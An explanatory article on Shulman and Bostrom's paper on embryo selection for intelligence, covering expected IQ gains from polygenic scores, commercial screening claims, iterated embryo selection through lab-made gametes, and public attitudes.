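# Shulman and Bostrom's "Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement" and Iterated Embryo Selection

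## How much IQ can be gained by choosing among embryos

Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement means testing the DNA of several embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and transferring the one with the highest predicted intelligence to the womb. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated how much this could raise children's IQ and how soon, and considered the consequences for society. Carl Shulman worked on the paper as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The institute announced the preprint in October 2013 (*New Paper*, 2013). Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who was then at Oxford.

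Shulman and Bostrom subtitled their paper "Curiosity or game-changer?" and concluded that embryo selection on its own may have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts ...". They thought eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could make the changes very large, partly because laboratories could then repeat the selection over several generations before any child was born. Both conclusions start from the gain in one round of selection.

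### Why siblings differ

In IVF, a clinic collects eggs, fertilises them in the laboratory and grows the embryos for several days. At about day five, the clinic can remove up to about ten cells from an embryo with little measurable effect on its development, according to *How to have Polygenically Screened Children*, and roughly half of American IVF cycles already include a test of such cells for missing or extra chromosomes. The clinic then has to choose an embryo to transfer. To select for intelligence, it runs a further analysis on the same kind of sample and uses the result to help it choose.

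That analysis produces a polygenic score, a number that predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, and hardly any has a large effect on its own.

How good a polygenic score could become depends on heritability, the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. The score can capture the additive part of heritability, which comes from adding up the effects of genetic variants. Ghose's *Heritability of Intelligence* reported that an early study of the DNA of several thousand Europeans traced about half of the differences in intelligence to the sum of many small genetic effects.

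Heritability describes a whole population, but a couple choosing among embryos needs to know how much their own possible children would differ. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, a process that King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* likens to a lottery. A child's additive genetic value is therefore the average of the two parents' values plus a random deviation. If parents pair up at random, that average has half the variance of a single person's value. The population's additive genetic variance stays roughly constant from one generation to the next, so the random deviation, which makes full siblings differ, must supply the other half. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so the genetic standard deviation among full siblings is 1/√2, or about 71%, of the population's.

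### The gain with a perfect predictor

Suppose that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos follow a bell curve around the couple's own average. Taking an embryo at random gains nothing on average. Taking the one with the highest prediction gains the expected maximum of *n* draws from that curve:

gain = multiplier for *n* embryos × spread of predicted IQ among the embryos

The multiplier is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo is expected to exceed the average, and it depends only on the number of embryos. For the spread, Shulman and Bostrom considered values between about 7 and 11 IQ points and chose 7.5, near the low, cautious end. They produced their table by simulating ten million couples.

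| Embryos to choose from | Multiplier | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

The value of 7.5 assumes a test that measures the whole additive genetic contribution to IQ without error. IQ tests are scaled so that the population's standard deviation is 15 points. If additive heritability is one half, the genetic variance among siblings is a quarter of the total variance in IQ, so their genetic standard deviation is 15 times the square root of a quarter, or 7.5 points. The gains in the table are therefore upper limits at that heritability, and no existing test comes near them.

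The gain from each extra embryo shrinks quickly because the tails of the bell curve thin out fast. Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds 7.3 IQ points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds 5.5. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who extended the paper's calculation in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016), explains that the tenth embryo has a one in ten chance of beating all the earlier ones, the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance, and a late embryo that does beat them does so by a smaller margin.

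A bell curve is also symmetrical, so the worst of ten embryos falls as far below the average as the best rises above it. With a spread of 7.5 points, the distance from worst to best is about 23 points, twice the gain from selection, which is measured from the average.

### What a real score delivers

With an imperfect score, only the part of IQ that the score predicts can be selected. If the score correlates with IQ at *r*, the spread of its predictions in the population is 15 × *r* points, and among siblings it shrinks by √2, as before:

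gain = multiplier × 15 × *r* / √2

The best-known public polygenic score for intelligence, from a study of about 270,000 people, predicts about 5% of the variance among adults, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*. That is a correlation of 0.22 (the square root of 0.05), which gives predictions among siblings a standard deviation of 2.4 IQ points. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then gain about 3.6 points.

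The score explains only a tenth as much variance as a perfect additive predictor would, but it delivers nearly a third of the gain. This is because the gain is proportional to the score's correlation with IQ, which is the square root of the variance explained. For the same reason, a score that explained four times as much variance would only double the gain.

Karavani and colleagues (2019) made the first thorough test of such estimates, using theory, simulation and real families. They put the average gain with the scores available at the time at about 2.5 IQ points, close to the 2.8 that the formula gives for five embryos. The family data included no intelligence tests, so for the real families they used height, which was easier to predict. The height score explained about 25% of the variance, five times as much as the intelligence score. In 28 large families, averaging around ten grown children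 each, the child with the highest score was the tallest in 7 families and shorter than the family's average in 5. Picking at random would have found the tallest child in about three families, so the score was informative, but a couple relying on it would usually have missed the tallest child, and a weaker score for IQ would miss more often.

The formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but many do not. Branwen's analysis starts from the same statistics as the paper but also accounts for these losses. On his reading of the evidence in 2016, common genetic variants could explain at least 33% of the variance in test scores, which caps the gain from ten embryos at 9 points. The best polygenic score then available would have yielded about 3 points. He used records from two groups of patients to model the number of eggs collected and the losses to chromosomal abnormalities,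 freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. In his model, the clinic transfers the top-ranked embryo first and works down the list until a healthy child is born or no embryos remain. With these losses, the expected gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

The largest correction anyone has made to the one-step estimate comes from the practical limits of IVF rather than genetics. Branwen notes that patients typically end up with about five embryos, and that the best of these may not survive thawing and the second best may fail to implant. Because the gain is proportional to *r*, doubling the score's accuracy would double his figures, but they would still be under 1.5 IQ points. His figures are for ordinary fertility patients, and a young couple who produced many healthy embryos would do better.

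Parents may also care about traits other than IQ. In *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with the psychologist Russell Warne, Jonathan Anomaly discusses why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, and the trade-offs between intelligence and health. Giving weight to another trait lowers the expected gain in IQ unless the same embryo is the best choice for both.

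### Predicting differences within a family

Embryo selection depends on a score's within-family accuracy, which is how well it predicts differences between siblings. So far *r* has stood for the correlation across a population of unrelated people, which can overstate that accuracy. A score may predict well among unrelated people partly because it picks up circumstances that go along with genes. For example, parents who carry variants linked to schooling also tend to have many books at home, and people of different regional ancestry differ in both genes and surroundings. All of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, so picking up these circumstances doesn't help to choose between them.

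Estimates of the loss vary considerably. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, compared twins with each other and with the wider sample, from childhood to early adulthood. Family-level effects were strongest for cognitive and educational traits, where differences between families accounted for about half of the scores' predictive power. Scores for height and body mass index lost less predictive power within families. If the correlation itself halves within families, the gain in the worked example falls from 3.6 IQ points to 1.8.

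In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev simulated 100,000 families, each selecting the embryo with the highest polygenic score. He assumed the score was as accurate as within-family heritability permits. Selecting from ten embryos gained about 6 IQ points, and the gain levelled off beyond ten. He compares this with the typical 8-point difference between one person's results on two tests taken thirty days apart. He also argues that real polygenic scores are less accurate than the simulated one, and that matching it would take genetic studies of at least several million families.

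A gain in IQ can be smaller than the noise in a test and still be real, because the noise averages out over repeated sittings and the gain would not. Gusev's stronger point is his ceiling of 6 points from ten embryos. Under the formula, that gain implies a score that explains about 14% of the variance between people, whereas Shulman and Bostrom assume 50% in their table. Nearly all of the difference between his 6 points and their 11.5 comes from this disagreement about how much of the heritability of IQ remains when siblings are compared.

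The most favourable measurement since then comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports how the company's genetic score performed in 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and 736 pairs aged nine and ten from an American study of child development. In the British sample, the score's correlation with results on a short reasoning test was 0.41 among people in general and 0.36 within families, about an eighth lower. The drop was even smaller among the American children, but that estimate is imprecise because there were so few pairs.

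The researchers then corrected for the tests' unreliability. UK Biobank's test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and the scores of people who take it twice correlate at only about 0.6. This noise lowers the measured correlation between genes and ability. To correct for it, the researchers divided the within-family correlation by the square root of the test's reliability, which gave 0.45 for the two samples combined. With ten embryos, the formula then gives a gain of 7.3 points, while the uncorrected British figure implies 5.8.

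There is a good case for the correction, because an embryo's genes affect the child's ability, which a brief test measures badly. A long, careful IQ test would show most of the corrected gain. The method assumes that whatever the short test fails to capture is noise. The researchers checked this assumption with statistical models that combine several tests, and these gave within-family correlations of about 0.44, nearly the same as the corrected figure.

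Outsiders have less information about the score itself because the researchers withheld how it was built, since it belongs to a commercial product. All three reviewers initially asked for the details, and one went on to recommend rejection without them. The journal's editor accepted the paper and acknowledged that nobody else can verify the variance figures. The researchers repeated their analyses with a score built from public data and report that the main findings held, including the modest loss within families. That supports their view of the genetics more than it supports the accuracy of the product. The conflict with Lin and colleagues also remains unresolved, because the two teams used different scores on people of different ages.

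The expected gain also depends on the couple's ancestry. The score kept 66% of its effect among African Americans, so an African American couple could expect about two thirds of the gain.

In October 2026 a team led by Loïc Yengo published within-family heritability estimates for 14 traits, using the testing company 23andMe's data on 500,000 pairs of siblings. This much bigger study could have narrowed the dispute over heritability, but it left out cognitive ability and educational attainment because of "ethical restrictions". The psychologist Eric Turkheimer calls the omission foolish in *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability* (2026).

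### The 14-point claim

Herasight entered the market in 2025 with a predicted gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, as Scott Alexander describes in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. The within-family correlation of 0.45 gives about the same range, with a gain of 5.5 points for five embryos and 8.9 for twenty.

Its competitor Nucleus Genomics, an American company backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, claims a difference of 14 IQ points among embryos, which sounds much larger. The figure comes from a technical document that Nucleus published in September, and Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, brought it to a wide audience in November. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the embryos with the highest and lowest predicted IQs differ by an average of 14.3 points in a group of ten and 10.8 points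 in a group of five.

The comparison is therefore between the best embryo and the worst. Parents who skip the test can expect an average embryo, and by Nucleus's own method the top embryo is about 7.2 IQ points above the average one.

The formula reproduces these numbers. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank and found that it explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability. That is a correlation of 0.44, for which the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points with ten embryos. Doubling that gain gives a difference of 14.2 points between the best and worst embryos, which matches Nucleus's figure to within rounding.

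The expected benefit of Nucleus's score is thus nearly the same as that of Herasight's, and the figures of 14 and 7 points differ because they are based on different comparisons.

Critics have questioned both the accuracy of the predictions and how they are presented. Alexander reports that in 2025, before the newer models came out, Herasight, a rival of Nucleus, accused it of making misleading and unreliable predictions. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticized the "genetic optimization" that Nucleus advertised at its launch as marketing that disregards legitimate science. On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. According to Radar Digital, it found that the company's evidence did not show that it could accurately identify which embryo would have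 the highest IQ in adulthood. Nucleus disagreed and will appeal, as The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) also reports.

The advertising body's objection is compatible with a real average gain, because selecting embryos with a test can raise average IQ by several points even if the chosen embryo usually isn't the one that would have had the highest IQ. Karavani and colleagues' height score explained more variance than Nucleus's IQ score does, and it still identified the tallest child in only a quarter of families.

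In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated that polygenic screening of embryos lacks the evidence of efficacy and safety needed to offer it clinically, and that selection for traits such as intelligence lies outside reproductive medicine. All the predicted gains come from models and from data on siblings conceived without selection. According to Branwen, the first baby from this kind of screening was born in mid-2020, so it will be more than a decade before the predictions can be checked directly against adult IQ.

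## How iterated embryo selection would work

Shulman and Bostrom call selection repeated over several laboratory generations iterated embryo selection (IES). Their paper sets out four steps:

1. Test the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the best predictions.
2. Take stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
3. Cross the new sperm and eggs to produce new embryos.
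4. Repeat until large genetic changes have accumulated.

Stem cells from an early embryo can become any type of cell in the body, including eggs and sperm (gametes). Iterated embryo selection depends on making gametes from these stem cells in the laboratory, a process called in vitro gametogenesis. If each generation took six months, ten generations would take five years instead of two or three centuries.

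Livestock researchers proposed iterated embryo selection first, according to Branwen's *History of Iterated Embryo Selection*. In 1989 Betteridge and colleagues proposed breeding cattle through several generations of eggs taken from fetuses, with sperm from a different elite bull each time. They had no way to test the embryos' DNA, so the line could only approach the average of the bulls. Georges and Massey added genetic markers in 1991. In 1998 Haley and Visscher proposed a version that almost everyone later forgot, called "whizzogenetics", which replaced the animals with cells in culture that would form gametes, fertilise one another and go through selection again.

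Shulman came up with the idea independently and described it in 2009, as "iterated embryo selection", in the notes to a forecasting tool on MIRI's website. The bioethicist Robert Sparrow arrived at it separately in 2013 and named it "in vitro eugenics". He believed he was the first to discuss repeating the cycle for reproduction.

### Why the gains add up

A selected embryo still carries many unfavourable variants. It has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and at thousands of places only one copy has the better variant. Eggs and sperm form through meiosis, a pair of cell divisions that shuffles the two copies and passes on a random half, so some carry more of the embryo's good variants than others. Combining eggs and sperm from two selected embryos produces a new batch of embryos that varies about as much as the first, around a higher average.

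A single large batch never moves that average. It has to reach further and further into the thin tail of the same bell curve.

Suppose a laboratory has a perfect predictor and 32 unrelated donors paired into 16 couples, and the spread among siblings is 7.5 points, as before. The laboratory makes ten embryos from each couple, keeps the best one from each, and crosses those 16 in eight pairs. The number of pairs halves every round, and after five rounds one embryo is left. No cross involves relatives, so the spread stays at 7.5 points and every round adds 11.5 points. The final embryo should be about 58 IQ points above the donors' average, and the laboratory will have tested 310 embryos. Choosing the best of 310 embryos from one couple would gain about 22 points.

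Shulman and Bostrom gave upper bounds of 65 points for five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten and 130 points for ten rounds, and noted that returns would diminish. Multiplying the gain from a single round by the number of rounds gives somewhat lower figures of 58 and 115 points.

Herasight's researchers reported a within-family correlation of 0.45, which is a realistic figure for a score. At that correlation, one round gains 7.3 points. Simple addition gives 37 points after five rounds and 73 after ten, assuming the score works as well in the tenth generation as in the first.

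### Why the score would wear out

Most of the variants in a polygenic score are markers, which don't affect intelligence themselves but are usually inherited with a nearby variant that does. Meiosis cuts and rejoins chromosomes, which sometimes separates a marker from its causal variant, and selecting for that marker then achieves nothing. Breeders deal with this by measuring new animals and re-estimating the score. An IES programme could do the same only by pausing until children born from its embryos were old enough to test.

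Branwen offers a rough guess that a score for intelligence would fall to about 10% of its effectiveness within five to ten generations. A loss of a fifth in each round gets there in about ten:

| Rounds of choosing 1 in 10 | Shulman and Bostrom's upper bound | Perfect predictor | Correlation of 0.45, no loss | Correlation of 0.45, losing a fifth each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 11.5 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
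| 5 | 65 | 58 | 37 | 25 |
| 10 | 130 | 115 | 73 | 33 |

Markers probably separate from causal variants too slowly to explain this much loss of accuracy. A marker 100,000 DNA letters from its causal variant separates from it about once in a thousand meioses, so ten rounds would break only about 1% of such links. Selection itself is a more likely cause. It favours the variants with the largest estimated effects, some of which are overestimated by chance, and it leaves behind the variation that the score measures worst. The last column is closer to a pessimistic case than to a forecast, but nobody has run the experiment needed to establish the rate in people.

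### Donors, inbreeding and relatedness

Selection also uses up genetic variation. Once every embryo in a line has two copies of a favourable variant, that variant is fixed and further selection at that place in the genome is impossible. This takes a long time for a trait as complex as intelligence. In Branwen's simplified model, 10,000 variants of equal effect each have a frequency of 50%. Most people have close to 5,000 favourable variants, with a standard deviation of only 50. Raising average IQ by 15 points requires raising the frequency of the favourable variants from 50% to about 50.6%.

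The greater danger is losing good variants by chance because too few embryos become parents. The geneticist Alan Robertson showed in 1960 that the total gain from this kind of breeding is less than twice the effective number of breeding individuals times the gain in the first generation. With an effective number of 50 and a first-generation gain of 10 points, the limit is 1,000 points. Real breeding experiments usually fall well short of their limits, but a ten-round programme with plenty of donors would face other problems before it ran out of variants.

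Starting with a single couple would be much worse. If the laboratory always crossed the two best siblings, the standard formulas for inbreeding give a gain of about 43 points after five rounds with a perfect predictor, against 58 with unrelated donors, because relatives share long stretches of DNA and their offspring vary less. The final embryo would also have two identical copies of about 59% of its genome, compared with 25% for the child of a brother and sister. Many harmful variants do damage only when both copies of a gene carry them, so such an embryo might well not survive. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes Shulman and Bostrom's warning that IES would need either a large supply of donors or "substantial selective power" spent on removing harmful recessive variants.

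Using many donors weakens the genetic tie between child and parents. With 32 donors and five rounds, each donor is genetically a great-great-great-grandparent and contributes about 3% of the child's DNA. A couple who were both donors would together contribute about 6%. One partner could still be a full genetic parent if the clinic combined that partner's own sperm or egg with an egg or sperm from the final generation, but this would halve the gain.

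A shared programme would also cost far less per child than a custom one. Branwen calculated that a custom programme for one couple, using the weak scores of 2016, would cost about $144,000 for a gain of 15 points. A shared programme costing $100 million would come to about $2,000 a child if it supplied the roughly 52,000 IVF births he assumed for its first year. Shulman and Bostrom were describing a shared programme when they wrote that, after a fixed investment, parents could get embryos from the final generation cheaply. IES would then compete more with egg and sperm donation than with ordinary IVF.

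### Damage in the dish and side effects

Every round requires weeks or months of cell culture, where cells pick up mutations and the fastest-growing ones take over, healthy or not. Bao, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species*, report that chromosome abnormalities arise more often when stem cells from less-studied animals spend a long time in culture. *From Somatic Cells to Offspring*, an October 2026 review on breeding livestock and endangered species with laboratory gametes, recommends limiting selection during long culture and choosing diverse donors. An IES laboratory would read each embryo's DNA in every round, so it could discard embryos with detectable genetic damage, but ordinary sequencing would miss faults in the chemical marks that switch genes on and off.

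Variants that raise intelligence may also affect other traits, and repeated selection magnifies these effects. If intelligence had a genetic correlation of 0.2 with some unwanted trait, one round with a perfect predictor would raise that trait by about 0.2 genetic standard deviations, which few people would notice. Five rounds would raise it by 1.1.

Branwen thinks selection is unlikely to backfire seriously, since variants linked to higher intelligence also tend to be linked to lower risks of disease. He would still select on a weighted index of many traits, with penalties for pushing any one trait far from the average. That seems a sensible precaution, but it covers only traits that have a good score.

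### Predictions beyond any living person

Some of the numbers above are outside the range of people who have ever lived. Researchers estimate the effects of genetic variants from differences among ordinary people, and IQ scores are defined by rank in a population. If the donors average 100, five rounds with a perfect predictor would lead to an IQ of 158, which about one person in 17,000 reaches. Ten rounds would lead to 215, which on a bell curve is rarer than one in 100 trillion, and no test could measure it.

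Breeding results are the best reply to the charge that such predictions are meaningless. Branwen points out that cows once gave hundreds of litres of milk a year and now give more than 10,000. Maize breeders drove oil content to about zero, and it rose again when they reversed the selection, so the plants still had plenty of variation. One experiment increased the flying speed of fruit flies more than 85-fold. In each case, breeders accumulated small genetic effects and produced animals or plants far outside the original range.

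Shulman put limits on this argument in the discussion under *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, a forum post about Sparrow's paper. Another reader had cited the physicist Steve Hsu's speculation that selection could in theory add 30 to 40 standard deviations. Shulman answered that the estimate was noisy, and that a standard deviation of additive genetic effects is worth about 10 IQ points, not 15. He also noted that effects may add up neatly only because most of the variants are rare. People seldom have two copies of one, or several that act on the same biological pathway, so nobody knows whether a second copy helps as much as the first.

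Shulman's last objection was that farm animals were bred for traits such as milk yield that had little value in the wild, often at the expense of their ability to survive there. Evolution has probably already made more of the easy gains in intelligence than in such traits. Shulman did think some gains were left, for example because people now have enough food to support a brain that uses more energy, but he concluded that "generalizations from deformed farm animals bear only so much weight".

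Breeders also see each generation grow up and drop the lines that go wrong, whereas IES would run through five or ten generations before anyone could observe the resulting people. The breeding record is good evidence that variation would last through ten rounds, but much weaker evidence that the tenth generation would be healthy or as intelligent as predicted. Branwen regards gains beyond five standard deviations, or 75 IQ points, as unknown territory. He suggests raising intelligence by only a few standard deviations at a time, then waiting to see how the children turn out. This would lose most of the speed that makes IES attractive, but even the first stage could produce a larger gain than any possible with one-step selection.

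### How far laboratory eggs and sperm have come

The second and third steps already work in mice. In 2016, Katsuhiko Hayashi's team turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy, fertile pups, according to Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026). *Initiation of meiosis from human iPSCs under defined conditions* (August 2025) describes the usual method in mice. Researchers first turn stem cells into precursors of eggs and sperm. They then grow these precursors next to cells from an ovary or testis, which helps erase the old chemical marks on the DNA, and add retinoic acid to start meiosis.

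Researchers have completed part of this process with human cells. Tian and Zhang (2025) report in *Advances in in vitro oocyte generation from pluripotent stem cells* that laboratories can make the precursors from human stem cells. The August 2025 paper describes how to start meiosis in human cells without the supporting tissue. In June 2026 Conception, a company trying to make human eggs for fertility treatment, announced that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and grown these into miniature ovaries containing primary oocytes, which are early eggs that have begun but not completed meiosis. The company still has to grow them to maturity.

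Sperm are at a similar stage. A team led by Kotaro Sasaki at the University of Pennsylvania combined human and macaque stem cells with cells from developing mouse testes and transplanted the mixture into live mice. According to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, the cells became early sperm precursors and some began meiosis, but none matured. Bao and colleagues found that, except in mice, nobody had got stem cells to develop past the spermatid, an immature sperm cell. Some groups now claim to have made human sperm in the laboratory. Delange's *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (2026) covers how researchers have examined those claims and the safety problems that remain.

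IES would require making working eggs and sperm repeatedly. Human cells would have to complete both divisions of meiosis with the right number of chromosomes, erase the chemical marks inherited from the previous generation, and lay down new ones, which differ between eggs and sperm. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a long online survey of these techniques, treats correct marking as a central problem for all of them. Embryos in the middle rounds would only have to yield sound stem cells, even if they could not become babies. Embryos in the last round would have to be healthy in every respect, despite any changes accumulated over the earlier rounds.

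If laboratories learn to make eggs from embryos well before they learn to make sperm, they could still do a limited version of iterated selection. They could make eggs from a selected female embryo, fertilise them with an ordinary man's sperm, select among the resulting embryos and repeat. But each cross with unselected sperm would halve the gain so far. With a perfect predictor and ten embryos a round, the total gain would be 11.5 IQ points after the first round, 17 after the second and 20 after the third, and would never pass 23.

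Forecasts of human gametes from stem cells have a poor record. Shulman and Bostrom cite a 2008 prediction by the Hinxton Group, an international panel on stem-cell research, that these gametes would be available within ten years, and a 2013 view that human use might be "10 or even 50 years in the future". The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* quotes a median forecast of 2033 for the first live birth, from the prediction site Metaculus. The forecast had moved from 2036 to 2033 by November 2024, before Conception's early eggs, so it doesn't show what forecasters think now. A birth in 2033 would show only that one pass through the cycle can work, and repeating it reliably would take longer. Shulman and Bostrom also thought that restrictions on research with human embryos might lead to major use in livestock first.

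### Other routes to large changes

Two alternatives might avoid repeated generations. In chromosome selection, a laboratory would pick the better of each parent's two copies of every chromosome and assemble them in one embryo. Branwen estimates that this could gain about two standard deviations with a score that explains a third of the variance. In multiplex editing, which *How to Make Superbabies* proposes, the laboratory would change many variants directly. It would need to know which variants are causal, whereas selection can use markers that are only correlated with the trait.

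## Adoption, social effects and the paper's timelines

Shulman and Bostrom's question, "Curiosity or game-changer?", has no single answer in their paper, because the effect on society depends on how much each selected child gains and on what share of births involve selection. They combined four strengths of selection with three levels of use and described what might follow in each case:

| Share of births | Best of 2 embryos (4 points) | Best of 10 (12 points) | Best of 100 (19 points) | IES (100+ points) |
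|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.25% ("marginal fertility practice") | Negligible over one generation; the controversy matters more than the direct effects | The same | Selected people are a noticeable minority in the most intellectually selective jobs | Selected people dominate elite science, law, medicine and engineering |
| 10% ("elite advantage") | Slight effect on intelligence; a minority has a visible edge if parents also select for other traits | Selection accounts for a large fraction of Harvard undergraduates; the second generation dominates demanding professions | Selected people dominate those professions in the first generation | "Posthumanity" |
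| Over 90% ("new normal") | Learning disabilities are much rarer; the number of people above high IQ thresholds more than doubles in the second generation | Education and incomes grow substantially; very high IQs are many times as common in the second generation | IQs typical of eminent scientists are at least 10 times as common in the first generation, and thousands of times in the second | "Posthumanity" |

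The gains from one round of selection are rounded upper limits that assume a perfect predictor. Bostrom uses "posthumanity" to mean people whose abilities far exceed the present human range. The United States has roughly 3.6 million births a year, so the three levels of adoption would mean about 9,000, 360,000 and more than 3.2 million children from selected embryos annually.

### Why small gains matter at the top

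A modest average gain greatly increases the proportion of very high scorers because the bell curve falls so steeply at the high end. An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the average, and 0.135% of people exceed it. For children who gain 12 points, the average is 112, so 145 is only 2.2 standard deviations above average, and about 1.4% of them exceed it.

Suppose that 10% of children, chosen at random, receive this gain. Among a million children, about 1,390 of the 100,000 selected ones exceed 145, as do about 1,215 of the other 900,000. The selected tenth makes up 53% of everyone above the line. The same calculation for the other gains gives:

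| Gain in IQ points | Chance of exceeding 145 | Share of everyone above 145 if 0.25% of children gain | Share if 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31% | 0.6% | 20% |
| 12 | 1.4% | 2.5% | 53% |
| 19 | 4.2% | 7% | 77% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 65% | 99% |

These figures fit the paper's descriptions well, except that the increase of "thousands of times" holds only for a very high threshold. Two generations of 19-point gains would make scores above 145 a little over 200 times as common, and the increase reaches 2,000 times only at a threshold of about 160.

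Picking the best embryo removes some of the variation between siblings, so the selected children's scores spread out slightly less than the calculation assumes. With a perfect predictor and ten embryos, the standard deviation falls from 15 to about 13.7 points, and the selected tenth's share of the top group falls from 53% to about 40%. With two embryos, the share falls from 20% to 15%. Herasight's corrected correlation implies a gain of 7.3 points from ten embryos, which would give a share of about 28%.

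Real users would not be a random sample either. If they were richer and better educated than average, their children would be over-represented at the top even without embryo selection, so it would be hard to tell how much selection had added.

### Whether it would pay

Bostrom expected higher lifetime earnings and lower health costs to attract parents. The strength of that argument depends heavily on the size of the gain. Suppose each IQ point raises earnings by 1%, and an average worker earns $48,000 a year from age 22 to 65. Discounted at 3% a year, those earnings are worth about $600,000 at birth, so one IQ point is worth about $6,000. Selecting among five embryos at Herasight's correlation would gain 5.5 points, worth $33,000. But if Branwen's estimates of IVF losses still hold, ordinary patients using a score this accurate would gain only 1 to 1.7 points, worth $6,000 to $10,000.

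Couples who need IVF anyway would pay only for the test. Fertile couples would also have to pay for IVF and go through hormone injections and egg collection. Parents bear these burdens immediately, while the extra earnings go to the child decades later.

Society would also benefit from a more productive workforce, which gives governments a reason to subsidise selection. Bostrom named China and Singapore as countries that might promote it, and thought others would follow for fear of falling behind.

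### Whether opinion would shift

Shulman and Bostrom thought opinion might change quickly once embryo selection was available, as it had for IVF. Bostrom compares polls on the two in his slides *Genetic Interventions*. The share of Americans who said they would use IVF if they were infertile rose from 18% in 1969 to 53% in 1978, after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. In 2004, 68% approved of selecting embryos to avoid a fatal childhood disease, but only 28% approved of selecting for strength or intelligence.

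The comparison with IVF has weaknesses. Different polling firms ran the two surveys, nine years apart, so part of the shift may have come before Brown's birth. IVF also gave infertile couples a baby they could not otherwise have had, and anyone could see that it had worked, whereas nobody could see an average gain of five IQ points by looking at a child. Prenatal testing for Down's syndrome may be a closer comparison. The test is simple and the condition is serious, yet many people decline testing because they would not end the pregnancy whatever the result.

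The 2004 survey also suggested that the most likely users were the least supportive. About 23% of women approved of selecting for strength or intelligence, compared with 33% of men. Support was 10 percentage points lower among the richest respondents than among the poorest, and 5 points lower among the most educated than among the least educated.

More recent evidence on education points the other way. A survey published in *Science* in 2023 asked 6,823 Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF and could screen embryos for educational attainment safely and for free. According to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review, 38% said they would more likely than not do it, and willingness was higher among people under 35 and the better educated. Progress Educational Trust puts the share at 43%. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that people were more willing to use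 the service when told that most others in their position did. Bostrom had predicted such a bandwagon effect, though it was modest in the survey.

General approval of selecting for traits has barely changed in twenty years. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) found that 72–77% of Americans approved of selection for health conditions but only 30–36% for other traits. In a second sample, people who first read about possible concerns were less likely to approve, though most of the difference was in how many were unsure rather than how many disapproved.

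A study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 suggests that such surveys understate how willing people would be to use embryo test results in a clinic. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos*, Edmond Awad and colleagues divided 1,467 Americans into two groups. The researchers asked the first group which tests they would want. They gave the second group test results for pairs of embryos and asked them to choose one from each pair.

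| Attribute | Would test for it | Drop in the chance of picking an embryo at raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 percentage points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

Once people had the information, they avoided a raised chance of low IQ nearly as often as a raised chance of heart disease. A parallel study of 623 adults in China found the same pattern with slightly larger gaps. Many patients may therefore use an IQ prediction they would not have asked for, and a clinic that already reads each embryo's DNA can add one to its report.

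The researchers asked about avoiding low IQ, so the study doesn't show that 65% of Americans would select for high intelligence. Avoiding low IQ sounds more like preventing a disability, and they think this wording may explain much of the difference from earlier surveys. The choices were also hypothetical, and the tidy presentation made IQ predictions look as reliable as those for heart disease.

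### What companies sell and what the rules allow

Companies sold predictions of disease first and predictions of intelligence later. Genetic Literacy Project's *The first child selected as an embryo* (2021) reports that the parents of the first child selected with a polygenic score chose her from four embryos for the best odds of avoiding heart disease, diabetes and cancer. By December 2026, Nucleus was offering screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predictions of height, body mass index, hair and eye colour, and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026).

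Prices are high. Herasight's service appears to cost $25,000, based on the title of a consumer technology show's episode about it, *The $25,000 Embryo Audit* (2026).

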